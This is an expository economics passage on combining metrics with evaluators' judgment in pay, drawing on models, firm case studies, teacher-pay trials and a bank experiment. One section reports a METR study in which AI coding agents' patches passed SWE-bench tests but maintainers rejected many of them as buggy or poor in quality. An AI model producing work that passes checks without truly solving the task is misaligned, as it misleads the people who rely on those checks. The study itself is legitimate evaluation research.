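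When distortion exceeds 19/6, a firm that breaks its promise has no profitable fallback, so it closes and loses all its future profit. A better metric no longer improves the firm's position after cheating, but it still makes the job worth more, so the firm can credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus.

At 8 per cent, the discretionary bonus rises modestly, from $694,000 with no metric to $737,000 with a metric that would just break even if used alone. The effect on the metric bonus is less certain, because a better metric justifies more weight but a larger discretionary bonus reduces the need for the metric bonus.

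At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the firm may be able to offer the job only if it uses the metric, because no discretionary bonus is believable by itself. For example, a metric with a distortion of 5 would lose the firm about $6,000 a year if used alone. But a metric bonus of $76,000 combined with a discretionary bonus of $541,000 gives a yearly profit of about $48,700, which is worth $541,000 today and is just enough to make the promise believable. If the firm dropped the metric bonus and kept the same promise, profit would be about $45,800 a year. That is worth only $509,000 today, so the firm would rather break the promise and keep the $541,000.

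So a metric bonus that adds only $3,000 a year to profit makes a promised bonus seven times its size credible. This works for distortions from 19/6 to about 10.3. Just below the upper limit, the worker can still believe a promised bonus of about $407,000. Above it, the metric is too poor to close the gap, and the arrangement collapses all at once.

### Would a cheated worker accept the metric?

The change from harm to help at 19/6 depends on how a worker behaves after the firm has cheated him. Baker and colleagues assume that he will keep working for the metric bonus, but they also explain why he might not. A formal contract usually comes with informal promises. For example, a pieceworker who finds a faster method needs to trust that the firm will not respond by cutting the rate, a danger economists call the *ratchet effect*. If the firm has just refused him a bonus, he has reason to expect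 that it will cut his rate too, and he may hide what he can do.

If breaking one promise also ruins the metric, a firm that breaks its promise has to close, however good the metric was. With a distortion of 12/13 and a discount rate of 8 per cent, the largest bonus the firm can credibly promise then rises from zero to about $764,000, and profit rises from $23,000 to $61,000.

The worker might also stay and demand a salary high enough to take all the profit from the metric contract, as in Levin's answer to the renegotiation problem. The firm would then be no better off than if it had closed, provided that it cannot replace him with someone who does not know what happened. Baker and colleagues expect the general pattern of their model to hold under such punishments, because more cooperation is possible whenever the relationship is worth more.

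The crowding-out result is therefore strongest where work is a series of separate deals, performance measures are clear, workers are easily replaced, and past dealings don't affect later ones. It is easier to doubt in a long employment relationship, where the formal terms themselves depend on goodwill.

### Correcting the metric afterwards

A firm can also use judgment to decide how much each metric counts. David Maister, a consultant to professional firms, described this in a case about Bennett, Strang and Farris, a fictional law firm based on several real ones. While the firm was small, its three founders divided the profits as they saw fit, and could usually persuade an unhappy partner that they had thought about it. After the firm grew, an elected committee took over. It collected data on measures such as hours billed, fees collected and clients brought in, but refused to say how much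 each would count because it feared that partners would tailor their work to the formula.

By the end of the case, the partners were complaining that the system was not objective enough. Baker and colleagues attribute the shift toward data to the firm's size, because nobody could judge a partner's contribution to the whole firm anymore. In a version of their model where the evaluator's assessment is distorted, worse judgment leads to a smaller discretionary bonus and a larger metric bonus. The main results of the simpler model still hold.

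Because the committee refused to fix the weights, it could also correct the data afterwards. If a boss can see how far the metric misrepresented the work, the ideal total bonus for reaching the target is the value of a success divided by μ.

In the $1 million job, suppose μ is 0.5 in half of all years and 1.5 in the other half. When μ is 0.5, the metric responds weakly to effort, and the ideal bonus for reaching the target is $2 million. When μ is 1.5, the metric responds too easily, and the ideal bonus is $667,000. With these bonuses, the worker makes the same ideal effort in both kinds of year and gains nothing from extra effort aimed only at raising the metric.

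Perfect correction can require the firm to pay $2 million, but it earns the firm only about $16,700 a year more than the best fixed bonus on the metric. The firm will therefore refuse to pay unless its discount rate is below about 0.8 per cent. Since the payment is never less than $667,000, the firm can write that amount into a formal contract and leave only the remaining $1.33 million to the boss's discretion. The most it can gain by cheating then falls by a third, and the highest discount rate at which the full correction is believable rises to 1.25 per cent.

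A less patient firm does better to guarantee still more of the bonus for reaching the target. At 2 per cent, the best arrangement guarantees $747,000 and adds a discretionary $533,000 in the sluggish years. Pay is then slightly too high in the easy years and well below the ideal in the sluggish ones. Baker and colleagues show that this compromise is worthwhile because a small increase in incentives does almost no harm where they are already right and brings a real benefit where they are much too weak.

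Above 2.5 per cent, no correction is believable in this example because the metric has a distortion of only 0.25, so a firm that cheats can still fall back on a very good formal contract. If the metric were more distorted, there would be more to correct and the firm would lose more by cheating. The model also assumes that the boss has perfect hindsight, which Baker and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

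### Rewarding only what the metric misses

Many companies already collect more measures than they can safely put in a contract. The *balanced scorecard*, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992, combines financial results with measures in areas such as customers and staff learning, chosen to reflect the company's strategy. A sales figure will hold up in court, but one side could dispute the result of a customer or employee survey because such surveys often have no settled method.

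Kaplan and Norton were wary of turning a scorecard into a bonus formula, because a manager might earn a large bonus by doing very well on a few measures and badly on the others. They preferred to decide on the reward after discussing the results with the manager. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, found that a formula can work if the measures together capture what the owner wants and a court can verify all of them. A suitable weighted sum then gives exactly the right incentives to a manager who doesn't mind risk. Problems arise when some of the measures can't go into the contract.

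Budde shows that the crowding-out result, in which good verifiable measures make promises about the rest unbelievable, need not apply here. His example fits the earlier salesperson with new and existing customers, at the same values and costs. Her ideal effort is one unit on each type of customer, for a net gain of $100.

Suppose the verifiable metric gives two points for each unit of effort on new customers and one for each unit on existing ones. The best bonus is then $60 a point. The employee spends 1.2 units on new customers and 0.6 on existing ones, and the net gain is $90. A second measure, such as a customer survey, rises only with effort on existing customers, but the firm cannot write it into a contract.

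The firm could drop the metric and promise the employee a discretionary bonus for ideal effort. The bonus would have to be at least $100 to cover the cost of that effort. If the firm cheated, it would return to the metric and lose $10 a year, so she can believe the promise only if the firm's discount rate is 10 per cent or less. The metric can therefore crowd out the bonus, because having it as a fallback limits what the firm loses by cheating.

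Budde's solution is to keep the $60 a point and promise a bonus only for closing the remaining gap. If the employee ignores the promise, she keeps $90 after subtracting the cost of her effort from her commission. If she makes the ideal effort, she earns the same $180 commission at a cost of $100, which leaves her $80. A discretionary bonus of $10 makes up the difference. The firm still loses $10 a year if it cheats, so the promise is believable at any discount rate up to 100 per cent.

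In Budde's model, a better metric never reduces the firm's profit. It makes breaking the promise to pay a discretionary bonus less costly to the firm, but it also shrinks the bonus by the same proportion. In Baker and colleagues' model, the discretionary bonus pays for success as a whole, including the part that the metric already rewards, so the promised bonus stays large while the penalty for breaking the promise shrinks.

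The $60 commission draws too much effort to new customers, so a bonus that closes the gap must count some of the metric's points against the salesperson while giving credit for the survey. It may be hard to explain to a salesperson that her excellent figures have lowered her evaluation. If the evaluator looked only at the survey, the firm would need a lower commission and a discretionary bonus of $12.50.

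Even a firm with a discount rate above 100 per cent can ask the salesperson to close part of the gap. At 200 per cent, it can promise her $4.44 for closing two-thirds of it, which raises the net gain by $8.89 a year. In this model, metrics and judgment also support each other when using the metric alone would be unprofitable. If the salesperson could get the equivalent of $97.50 elsewhere, a firm using only the metric would lose $7.50. Judgment alone could bring ideal effort only at discount rates up to 2.5 per cent, but the two together could do so at rates up to 25 per cent.

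These results assume that the evaluator can tell exactly how the employee's effort affected each measure, which Budde calls an extreme and optimistic case. The firm can then set a target that she is certain to hit if she does as asked, and pay her no more than is needed to compensate her for the extra effort. If luck affects the results, she may do as asked and still miss the target, or get the bonus without making the effort, and the firm may have to promise much more. Budde expected firms to give up some balance in return for precision. Kvaløy and Olsen (2023), in *Balanced Scorecards*, studied scorecards made of noisy measures that no court can verify and found that the best weights reflect this trade-off. Under common statistical assumptions, a simple weighted index can be the best basis for pay, and a more precise index works better.

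Evaluators may not use their discretion this way. Budde cites Christopher Ittner and colleagues' field study of a large financial services company that replaced a bonus formula with a scheme that allowed qualitative evaluation. Most of the weight went to financial measures, contrary to the purpose of a scorecard.

### Lincoln Electric

Lincoln Electric looks like the best evidence that metrics and judgment can strengthen each other, since it has relied heavily on both. Its workers had no base salary and instead earned piece rates and a year-end bonus that depended on their supervisor's merit rating. Using accounts from the 1970s and 1980s, Baker and colleagues report that Lincoln's workers earned about twice as much as the average manufacturing employee and produced more than twice the industry average.

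Management had a strong temptation to withhold the bonuses, which came to half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses, or about twice what it had left after tax. Withholding them for one year could have tripled net income, before the additional tax. In Baker and colleagues' reading, the piece rates helped to make the promise of bonuses believable by making the workers so productive that the company would have lost too much by breaking their trust. George Willis, then Lincoln's president, said in 1975 that the system would not work if employees did not believe that management was honest and impartial.

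Output also counted in the merit rating, although workers had already earned piece-rate pay for it, so the bonus was partly a subjective weight on measured output. A supervisor who knew that a worker had had an easy run of work, or had reached a high count at others' expense, could take this into account at the end of the year.

However, in the model, metrics support judgment when the firm could not survive on the metric alone. Lincoln dominated its industry, and it is hard to believe that it would have had to close if it had paid piece rates without a bonus. If it could have stayed profitable that way, the simple model implies that good piece rates should have weakened the bonus promise.

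The Lincoln case fits the explanation better if breaking that promise would also have undermined the piece rates. Lincoln's stated policy was to change a rate only after an important technological innovation, so a worker who became faster could expect to keep the gain. No court would have enforced that policy either. Baker and colleagues mention it as another promise backed by Lincoln's reputation, and their explanation may depend on it.

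Lincoln kept the promise even in 1992, when it made its first operating loss. Smart Business' *Creative destruction* later quoted Lincoln's director of corporate relations as saying that the company had paid a bonus every year since 1934. This suggests that management highly valued its workers' trust. We can't tell from this how much of that value came from the piece rates, because the company had also avoided layoffs for more than 60 years, which would also give workers a reason to trust it and to stay.

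Lincoln may also be a poor guide to other firms. According to IZA World of Labor's *The rise and fall of piecework*, very few workers in advanced economies are now on piece rates. Business schools have taught the Lincoln case for decades because the company did so well. Firms that tried a similar mixture and abandoned it are much less likely to become famous cases, but a comparison would have to include them.

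### O. M. Scott

O. M. Scott, the largest American producer of lawn-care products, allows a comparison over time. It belonged to the conglomerate ITT until December 1986, when the investment firm Clayton & Dubilier and Scott's managers bought it in a *leveraged buyout*, a purchase financed mostly with debt. Debt supplied 91 per cent of the money raised to buy Scott and a smaller ITT company (Baker and Wruck 1991, *Lessons from a Middle Market LBO*).

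Under ITT, Scott's managers received small bonuses that hardly changed from year to year. The new owners made bonuses vary much more. For the top managers, half of the bonus depended on company results, such as operating earnings and the money tied up in inventory and unpaid bills. The other half depended on personal goals that each manager agreed on with a superior every year, and the superior judged whether the manager had met them.

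Baker and colleagues attribute the growth of both halves to the debt. Scott now had to produce a lot of cash for its lenders, which gave it a clearer goal than it had as one division among many. Earnings and working capital measured progress toward that goal quite well, so in the model's terms the metric had become less distorted. Better metrics made the relationship between the company and its managers more valuable, so the company could credibly promise more based on a superior's opinion.

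Baker and Wruck report that Scott's sales rose by 25 per cent and its operating earnings by 56 per cent between the end of 1986 and September 1988, while spending on research and marketing also increased. But the managers and employees had acquired 17.5 per cent of the shares. A manager who owns part of the company has a reason to work harder regardless of what his superior thinks of him, and someone evaluating his personal goals may have less need to offer a large bonus.

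Wirtz (2005), in *A resource based interpretation of performance enhancing capital structure changes*, reads the same case differently. ITT had routinely turned down the managers' requests for capital and repeatedly vetoed a plan to sell more to professional lawn-care businesses. Clayton & Dubilier let them go ahead with the plan, and that part of the business grew by almost 40 per cent a year. The debt also forced Scott to learn to manage cash. A task force had two years to cut working capital by $25 million, or 42 per cent, and it taught managers to handle production, stock and payments more efficiently.

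Wirtz does not deny that incentives mattered, but thinks most of the improvement came from using the managers' knowledge and adding to it. This could also explain the personal goals. An owner who gives managers more freedom has to evaluate more decisions that no company-wide figure will capture. Scott might then have relied more on judgment even if its metrics had not improved.

Baker and colleagues offer their cases as evidence for both the model's mechanism and its predictions, and describe the observations as independently gathered. The Scott observations are only partly independent, since George Baker helped write both the original case study and the theory. The larger problem is that the theory can explain either outcome. If better metrics had led Scott to use *less* judgment, the explanation could be that the metrics had become good enough to fall back on. Ruling that out would require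 knowing what Scott would have earned from a metric-only contract after breaking its promises, which nobody observed.

A stronger test would study firms whose metrics improved for an outside reason, such as a new way of recording output, while their owners, debts and strategies stayed the same. It would also have to separate firms that could operate using the metric alone from those that could not, because the model predicts opposite changes in the two groups. Pooling them could produce an average effect near zero even if the theory were right about both.

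## What judgment notices that metrics miss

At Lincoln Electric and O. M. Scott, the pay system was only one of many possible reasons for good work. Random assignment isolates the effect of pay. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, randomly divided about 230 schools in a Pakistani private chain into three groups and gave the teachers in each group a different kind of raise. As far as they know, no earlier study in any industry had separated the effects of subjective and objective incentives.

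### Three ways to set a teacher's raise

In one group of schools, every teacher got a 5 per cent raise. In another, a manager (the principal or vice-principal) rated the teachers, and each teacher's raise depended on their rank within the school. In the remaining schools, the rank depended on pupils' test scores instead. Under both kinds of ranking, the top tenth of teachers got 10 per cent, most got 5 or 7 per cent, and about one in seven got 2 per cent or nothing.

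The set of raises was fixed, so the chain could not save money by having its managers rate everyone low. The trial therefore tests how useful the managers' judgment was, not whether teachers could trust their employer to pay.

The managers chose what to reward and gave each teacher between four and ten criteria, such as improving pupils' spoken English, managing behaviour or helping to plan an after-school event. The test-based ranking used *percentile value-added*, which compares each pupil with everyone in the chain who started at the same level. If a pupil began at the 40th percentile and later did better than 70 per cent of the others who had begun there, the teacher scored 70 for that pupil. The teacher's result was the average of these scores, so it rewarded progress rather than the luck of having an able class.

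At the end of the year, the researchers set and marked their own tests, surveyed the pupils and reviewed video of lessons. The table gives each scheme's effect compared with a flat raise. The last column shows how often chance would produce a gap at least this large between the two schemes if they had the same effect.

| Outcome | Raise by manager's rating | Raise by test scores | Chance of such a gap |
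|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 | 89% |
| Social and emotional development (standard deviations) | +0.02 | −0.03 | 9% |
| Love of learning (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.09 | 8% |
| Wish to change schools (standard deviations) | −0.03 | +0.09 | under 1% |
| Teaching quality (points on a 7-point scale) | 0.00 | −0.07 | 10% |
| Test preparation (minutes in 20) | +0.11 | +0.58 | 2% |
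| Teacher's days at work | +5.9 | +2.4 | 30% |

Teachers whose raises depended on a manager's opinion improved pupils' scores by 0.09 standard deviations, the same gain as teachers whose raises depended on the scores themselves. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. The gains also appeared on questions from international tests and from the previous year's syllabus, which teachers had no reason to drill.

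The evidence that judgment protected other parts of the job is weaker. Paying teachers by test scores made pupils more likely to want to change schools than paying by the manager's rating did. This is the clearest difference in the pupil survey, but it rests on a single question. Neither scheme differed reliably from a flat raise on the overall index of social and emotional development, and the two had similar effects on pupils' ethics, inquisitiveness and interest in the wider world.

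The videos show what teachers did to raise the scores. Teachers whose raises were based on test scores spent about 43 seconds of a 20-minute observation on practice tests and exam technique, compared with about 8 seconds for teachers on a flat raise. That is a fivefold increase, but still less than 4 per cent of the observed time. Lessons under score-based raises were also less student-centred. Overall teaching quality was lower too, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

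Teachers rated by their managers came to work on about six more days than teachers given a flat raise, who averaged 145 days. This fits the idea that a manager notices who is absent. But the increase is only weakly significant, and it was not statistically distinguishable from the smaller increase among teachers paid by test scores.

Andrabi and Brown (2019), in *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers*, registered their plan for the study only after the year of special raises had ended and they had looked at some of the grades and videos. The plan lists test scores and teachers' effort as the main outcomes, and pupils' social and emotional skills as secondary. It also describes a somewhat different design, with 155 schools and raises of up to 15 per cent. The random assignment still stands, but this is a reason to trust the equal test scores more than the differences that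 are only just significant.

### What the managers rewarded

The equal test scores are less surprising given that the managers' judgment included much of what the metric measured. Andrabi and Brown asked them to rate imaginary teachers whose test results, classroom discipline and attendance varied at random. Managers gave growth in test scores about twice as much weight as either discipline or attendance. In the schools where their ratings determined raises, they also tended to favour teachers with better test results and attendance.

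The ratings did not always match expert opinion about good teaching. Managers gave lower ratings to teachers with a harsh classroom climate, as one would hope, but also to teachers who let pupils do more of the talking.

Managers also differed in what they wanted. They set their teachers' goals for the year before anyone knew which kind of raise each school would get, and Andrabi and Brown compared schools where these goals affected pay with schools where they did not. When a manager had put more weight on test results, paying teachers by that manager's judgment raised test scores more, but it seems to have harmed pupils' social and emotional development. So judgment corrects a distorted metric only if the evaluator cares about what the metric leaves out.

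The accuracy of managers' ratings also mattered. Teachers said their manager's rating of a colleague would typically be off by 0.8 of a step on the five-step scale. In the fifth of schools with the largest reported errors, teachers put the error at more than two steps, and basing pay on managers' judgment had no detectable effect on test scores.

Many teachers regarded test scores as the less controllable basis for pay. Those whose managers rated them were more likely to agree that people who worked harder earned more. On an index of how noisy the basis for pay seemed, they scored 0.14 standard deviations lower than teachers paid by test scores. Andrabi and Brown estimate that each additional standard deviation of noise lowers pupils' scores by 0.17 standard deviations. Paying by judgment should therefore have raised scores by

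0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.024

relative to paying by test scores. Judgment also directed slightly less effort at the tests, which they estimate lowered scores by 0.03. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving a difference of −0.006, just as the trial found.

The estimate is too imprecise to support so close a match, since the true effect of noise could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. The same method explains only about half of the difference in social and emotional development. Still, noise may help explain why a manager's opinion might motivate teachers as well as a test does, since a manager can watch the teacher, while pupils' test scores also depend on their homes and on luck.

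These managers observed each teacher nearly five times a year, about twice as often as is usual in American schools, and spent more than a third of their working hours on teaching and managing teachers. A principal who rarely visits classrooms may not do as well. The pupils also came from well-off families, and the new raises lasted only one year.

### How well principals know their teachers

In *When Principals Rate Teachers*, published in Education Next, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren tested how accurately principals rate teachers. In February 2003 they asked all 13 elementary-school principals in a district in the western United States to rate 202 teachers from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including how well the teachers raised achievement in reading and maths. They then compared these ratings with each teacher's value-added, calculated from several years of test results.

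The correlation between principals' ratings and teachers' test results was 0.32 for reading and 0.36 for maths, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Principals were best at identifying the strongest and weakest teachers. When they placed a teacher in the top group, the rating matched the test data 52 per cent of the time in reading and 69 per cent in maths, compared with 14 and 26 per cent for random ratings. They were much worse at telling apart the teachers in the middle, even though their results varied widely.

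In reading, principals' ratings of teachers had a correlation of 0.56 with their pupils' average scores, much higher than the correlation with the pupils' improvement. Although the principals knew the teachers, they apparently gave them credit for having pupils who could already read well. A value-added formula avoids this mistake because it automatically adjusts for how well pupils could already read.

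Teachers with higher ratings went on to produce larger gains, but value-added in earlier years predicted those gains more accurately than the ratings did. In *Subjective and Objective Evaluations of Teacher Effectiveness*, Rockoff and Speroni (2011) found that subjective evaluations of New York City teachers predicted the gains of their future pupils about as well as objective measures did, and that the two complemented each other. An employer who wants to predict test scores would therefore do well to use both.

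These comparisons measure principals' ratings against test scores, so a principal gets no credit for noticing anything else. In Jacob and Lefgren's study, principals' overall ratings depended most on teaching and classroom management, but a teacher's relations with colleagues had more than half as much influence, and pupils' satisfaction had some. A principal might have been right to value a teacher for helping newer colleagues, but the test data could not confirm it.

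The principals also knew that their answers would stay confidential and affect nobody's pay. Grissom and Loeb (2017) point out that real evaluations differ because teachers receive the ratings. The results show what principals can tell about their teachers, which may be more than they would put in a formal evaluation.

### What a busy manager overlooks

A principal in a small school can visit every classroom, but a manager with a larger team has to choose what to watch, and this choice can distort effort much as a metric does. *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) examines an experiment that a German retail bank ran in 2003. Each branch that met its profit target received a bonus pool, which the branch manager divided among the staff. The managers had no systematic figures on each person's sales.

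In July the bank began telling the managers of 23 branches how much profit each employee had brought in, and told them to use those figures to set individual targets and divide the pool. Nothing changed in the bank's more than 225 other branches. The experiment tests what happens when managers who had relied on judgment also get a good metric.

Manthei and Sliwka model a manager who wants to be accurate but has limited time. When she has seen little of a task, she cannot tell skill from luck, so she sensibly stays close to what she expected beforehand. The share of an employee's extra profit that she gives credit for is

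*t* / (*t* + *k*),

where *t* is the time she spends watching the task and *k* measures how unreliable her observations are. Suppose *k* is one hour. If she spends three hours on an employee's loan sales and one on credit cards, an extra €1,000 of profit from loans earns the employee credit for €750, and the same profit from credit cards earns credit for €500. If she never looks at savings plans, extra profit from them earns no credit at all. With individual profit figures, the employee gets credit for the full €1,000 in every case.

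It makes sense for the manager to spend most of her time on the most profitable product, because mistakes about it matter most. This gives employees another reason to concentrate on that product and neglect the rest.

The bank's results fit this account. Loans brought in more than 90 per cent of profit, and the new figures did not change loan profits on average. Profits from investment products rose by about 18 per cent and those from savings plans by about 42 per cent, although the latter estimate is very imprecise. Part of the increase for savings plans came after the government proposed to end a subsidy for new plans, an opportunity that staff in the 23 branches exploited more than others did. Total profit rose by about 2 per cent.

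The figures helped most where a manager had many people to watch. In the largest fifth of branches, total profit rose by more than 5 per cent. In branches with six or fewer full-time staff it did not rise, because a 28 per cent gain in investment products came with a fall of nearly 3 per cent in loans. Everyone in a small branch sells everything, so staff probably spent more time on investments and less on loans. Manthei and Sliwka acknowledge other possible reasons for the difference between large and small branches. For example, individual figures also make it harder to free-ride on colleagues' efforts, which is a bigger problem in a large team.

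Employees also seem to have gamed the metric somewhat. They learned of the change two months in advance and immediately arranged about 11 per cent more customer appointments, but profits rose only after the bank began to record them by employee. In the 23 branches, appointments made in June also predicted July profits unusually well. Manthei and Sliwka infer that employees delayed some sales until they would count, much as Heinz's managers had moved shipments between years.

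The experiment also measured success with the same profit figure that now determined the bonuses. Six months of profit cannot show whether customers needed the investment products they bought. The Sears scheme had the same weakness. A branch manager who overheard the sales conversations might have known more about what customers needed than the bank's software recorded.

A later trial found that a metric can do less harm than the multitask argument suggests. In *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2026) compared three kinds of bonus for the staff who advise farmers in 131 subdistricts of Punjab, Pakistan. The first depended on digital records of staff activity, the second was up to supervisors, and the third was up to supervisors who faced light oversight. Staff reached out to farmers more and held longer meetings under all three, even though paying them for the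 number of visits might have led them to hurry through each one.

The metric mainly led staff to visit the same farmers again, while supervisors under light oversight arranged more training sessions and covered more places. The record of activity did not distinguish first visits from repeat visits, which matters if the aim is to help farmers who have had no advice.

### Code that passes its tests

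Studies of software can compare judgment and metrics on the same piece of work. Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from outsiders, and each has *maintainers* who decide which changes to *merge*, or add to the official version. Developers measure the skill of AI agents with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 such projects. An agent reads a description of a problem and writes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests to check whether the change works. The agent's score is the share of problems it solves.

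In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of these scores with maintainers' opinions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 of the problems. The agents used four Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for more work, and gave their reasons. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI agent had written each change.

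METR had tried the idea on a small scale in August 2025, with 18 tasks and a single model. Its own staff reviewed the resulting code and knew where it came from. The results are not directly comparable with those of the later study because the earlier tasks were much larger. Their human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68 per cent). METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI agents by 0.68, so an agent with 34 per cent of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

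The automated score averaged 24 percentage points higher than this adjusted rate and 35 points higher than the unadjusted one. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58 per cent of the problems, but that the maintainers would have merged their changes on only about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

METR counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection without showing most of them to the maintainers. This could have hidden good work that the tests wrongly rejected, but METR found only one such case in a check covering 27 problems. In nearly all of the disagreements, maintainers turned down changes that had passed the tests.

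Some of those changes did not solve the problem or contained bugs, and others broke a different part of the program. The tests were meant to detect these failures but didn't. In other cases the code worked, but the maintainer found it verbose or contrary to the project's standards, which the tests were not designed to measure. The mix of failures varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing changes failed on quality, so the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

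An employer who relied on the tests would have badly overestimated what these agents could do. METR estimated how long a task would take a person at the point where an agent fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's problems would take a person very long.

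The study does not show that the agents could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the complaints about quality. The models are also no longer the best available, so the 24-point gap does not measure the performance of current ones. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but they disappeared when it considered only models that were the best available at their release.

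### Rejecting work that others had accepted

Every one of the 47 human changes had passed a real review, yet the maintainers turned down 15 of them. If these rejections were random errors, judgment would be very unreliable. Two maintainers who each accepted a good change 68 per cent of the time, independently of each other, would agree about it only

0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 56 per cent

of the time, little better than tossing a coin. Asking three such maintainers and following the majority would raise the acceptance rate for good changes only to about 76 per cent.

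Randomness is probably not the whole explanation. The maintainers were looking at old problems in a copy of the project from that time, and could not run the usual automatic checks. A project's standards may also have risen since it merged the change. If so, two maintainers today might agree with each other but not with the original decision. METR does not report having two maintainers judge the same change, so its data cannot separate these explanations.

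The disagreement was mostly about finishing touches. The maintainers thought the human changes were, on average, 90 per cent of the way to being ready to merge, and that about 85 per cent of the changes were at least four-fifths of the way there. A yes-or-no decision turns a small difference of opinion into a complete rejection. But when METR instead asked whether a change was at least four-fifths of the way to being ready, the agents' scores were still only about half of what the tests suggested, so fussiness about details does not fully explain the gap.

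The size of the adjustment is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. The result is consistent with a true acceptance rate of anywhere from about 55 to 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial even at the low end.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers err only by rejecting good work, but someone who does that probably accepts some bad work too. The maintainers accepted roughly 39 per cent of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. If they accept 68 per cent of good changes and never accept a bad one, then about 58 per cent of those changes were good. If they also accept one bad change in ten, the share of good ones falls to about 51 per cent. Noise in the maintainers' judgment could therefore make the agents look better or worse than they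 were.

### When the reviewer and the tests disagree

When a reviewer disagrees with a metric, the reviewer is not necessarily right. The principals in Jacob and Lefgren's study, for example, were partly to blame for their disagreement with the reading data.

Some reasons for rejecting code can be checked. If a maintainer writes that a change breaks another part of the program, anyone can run the program to see whether it does. Someone could then add a test to catch the same mistake in future. In such cases, the maintainer has noticed a problem that the metric missed but could be extended to cover.

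Complaints about quality are harder to check. Maintainers are well placed to know what kind of code they want in the project, because they will have to read and repair it for years. But they can misjudge how much meeting that preference is worth. Untidy code may create many hours of work later, or it may run for ten years without anybody touching it.

Differences in how strict maintainers were may explain some of the gap. After METR's adjustment, the gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each in the study. Either pytest's tests are especially poor, or its maintainer was especially hard on AI-written code compared with human code, and the results don't show which. METR acknowledges that maintainers could sometimes have guessed from the style which changes came from AI agents.

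The Pakistani trial, by contrast, could check whether judgment worked by using outcomes that neither the managers nor the school chain controlled, such as results on the researchers' own tests. An equivalent study of code would merge some changes that pass the tests but fail review, along with some that pass both, and then count the bugs and hours of repair over the following year. If the rejected changes caused no more bugs and needed no more repair, the maintainers' standards would be mostly a matter of taste, and a principal who paid for a careful review of every change would be wasting money.

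## When evaluator and worker see the work differently

In *private evaluation*, only the principal sees how good the work is. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, gives the example of an analyst who writes a report for the boss and may never learn how useful it was. A supervisor who collects confidential opinions from a worker's colleagues also evaluates privately, as does a buyer who alone sees the condition of goods a supplier has shipped across the Atlantic. By contrast, a developer whose code a maintainer rejects can usually read the objections and run the code again.

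In the earlier models of discretionary bonuses, the worker knew when the firm had cheated him and could stop trusting it. Here he can't tell a dishonest bad report from an honest one.

### What honesty costs

Suppose a year's effort costs the worker $2,000 and raises the chance of a good result from 40 to 80 per cent. A bonus of $5,000 for a good result is just enough to make him work, because the extra 40 percentage points are worth $2,000 to him. But the firm will always report a bad result and keep the $5,000, unless a bad report costs it $5,000 too.

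The worker can't receive that $5,000, or he would earn the same after either report and have no reason to work. Georgiadis proves the general point in his lecture notes, *Principal-Agent Problem with Subjective Evaluations*. If one report cost the firm less than another, the firm would always give the cheaper one, so every report must cost it the same. But the worker's pay has to vary, so after some reports he must receive less than the firm gives up, and the two of them lose the difference. Lang (2023) notes that James Malcomson in 1984 and Lorne Carmichael in 1989 had already seen that subjective evaluation needs payments to a third party.

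A worker who always makes the effort still has a bad result one year in five, so the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If effort costs *c* and raises the chance of a good result from *q* to *p*, Fuchs's formula for the expected loss is

*c*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − *q*).

The loss disappears if effort guarantees a good result, because an honest firm then never has to report a bad one. It grows when results are a weaker signal of effort. If a worker who shirked had good results 60 per cent of the time instead of 40, the bonus would have to be $10,000 and the expected loss would be $2,000.

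Some baseball teams can fine their players but have to give the money to charity, so they gain nothing by fining a player unfairly. An outsider could also buy the right to the $5,000. He would expect to collect $1,000 a year and would pay about that much in advance, so the firm and the worker would lose nothing. But he would profit from every bad report, and could offer the firm a share of the money for giving one.

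### Conflict and compressed pay

In MacLeod (2003), *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, the firm loses from conflict because a worker who feels cheated may quit or work badly for months. Zábojník (2010), *Subjective Evaluations with Performance Feedback*, points out that the prospect of this loss can keep a firm honest even when the relationship will not continue indefinitely. In one example of the harm conflict can do, Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas linked labour strife at the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone to defective tyres, though that dispute was not about one person's evaluation.

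Conflict wastes less money when the worker has some idea of how good his work was. Suppose he thinks well of it 90 per cent of the time when the firm has seen a good result, and 30 per cent of the time when it has seen a bad one. He causes trouble only if he thinks well of his work and the firm reports that it was bad. If the trouble costs the firm $5,556, a false bad report costs $5,000 on average, which is enough to deter lying. An honest bad report costs only $1,667, so the expected loss from conflict falls from $1,000 a year to $333.

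MacLeod also found that subjective evaluation compresses pay, compared with pay based on a verifiable measure. Suppose the firm sees one of three results, with these chances:

| Result | With effort | Without effort |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 40% |
| Fair | 30% | 40% |
| Good | 60% | 20% |

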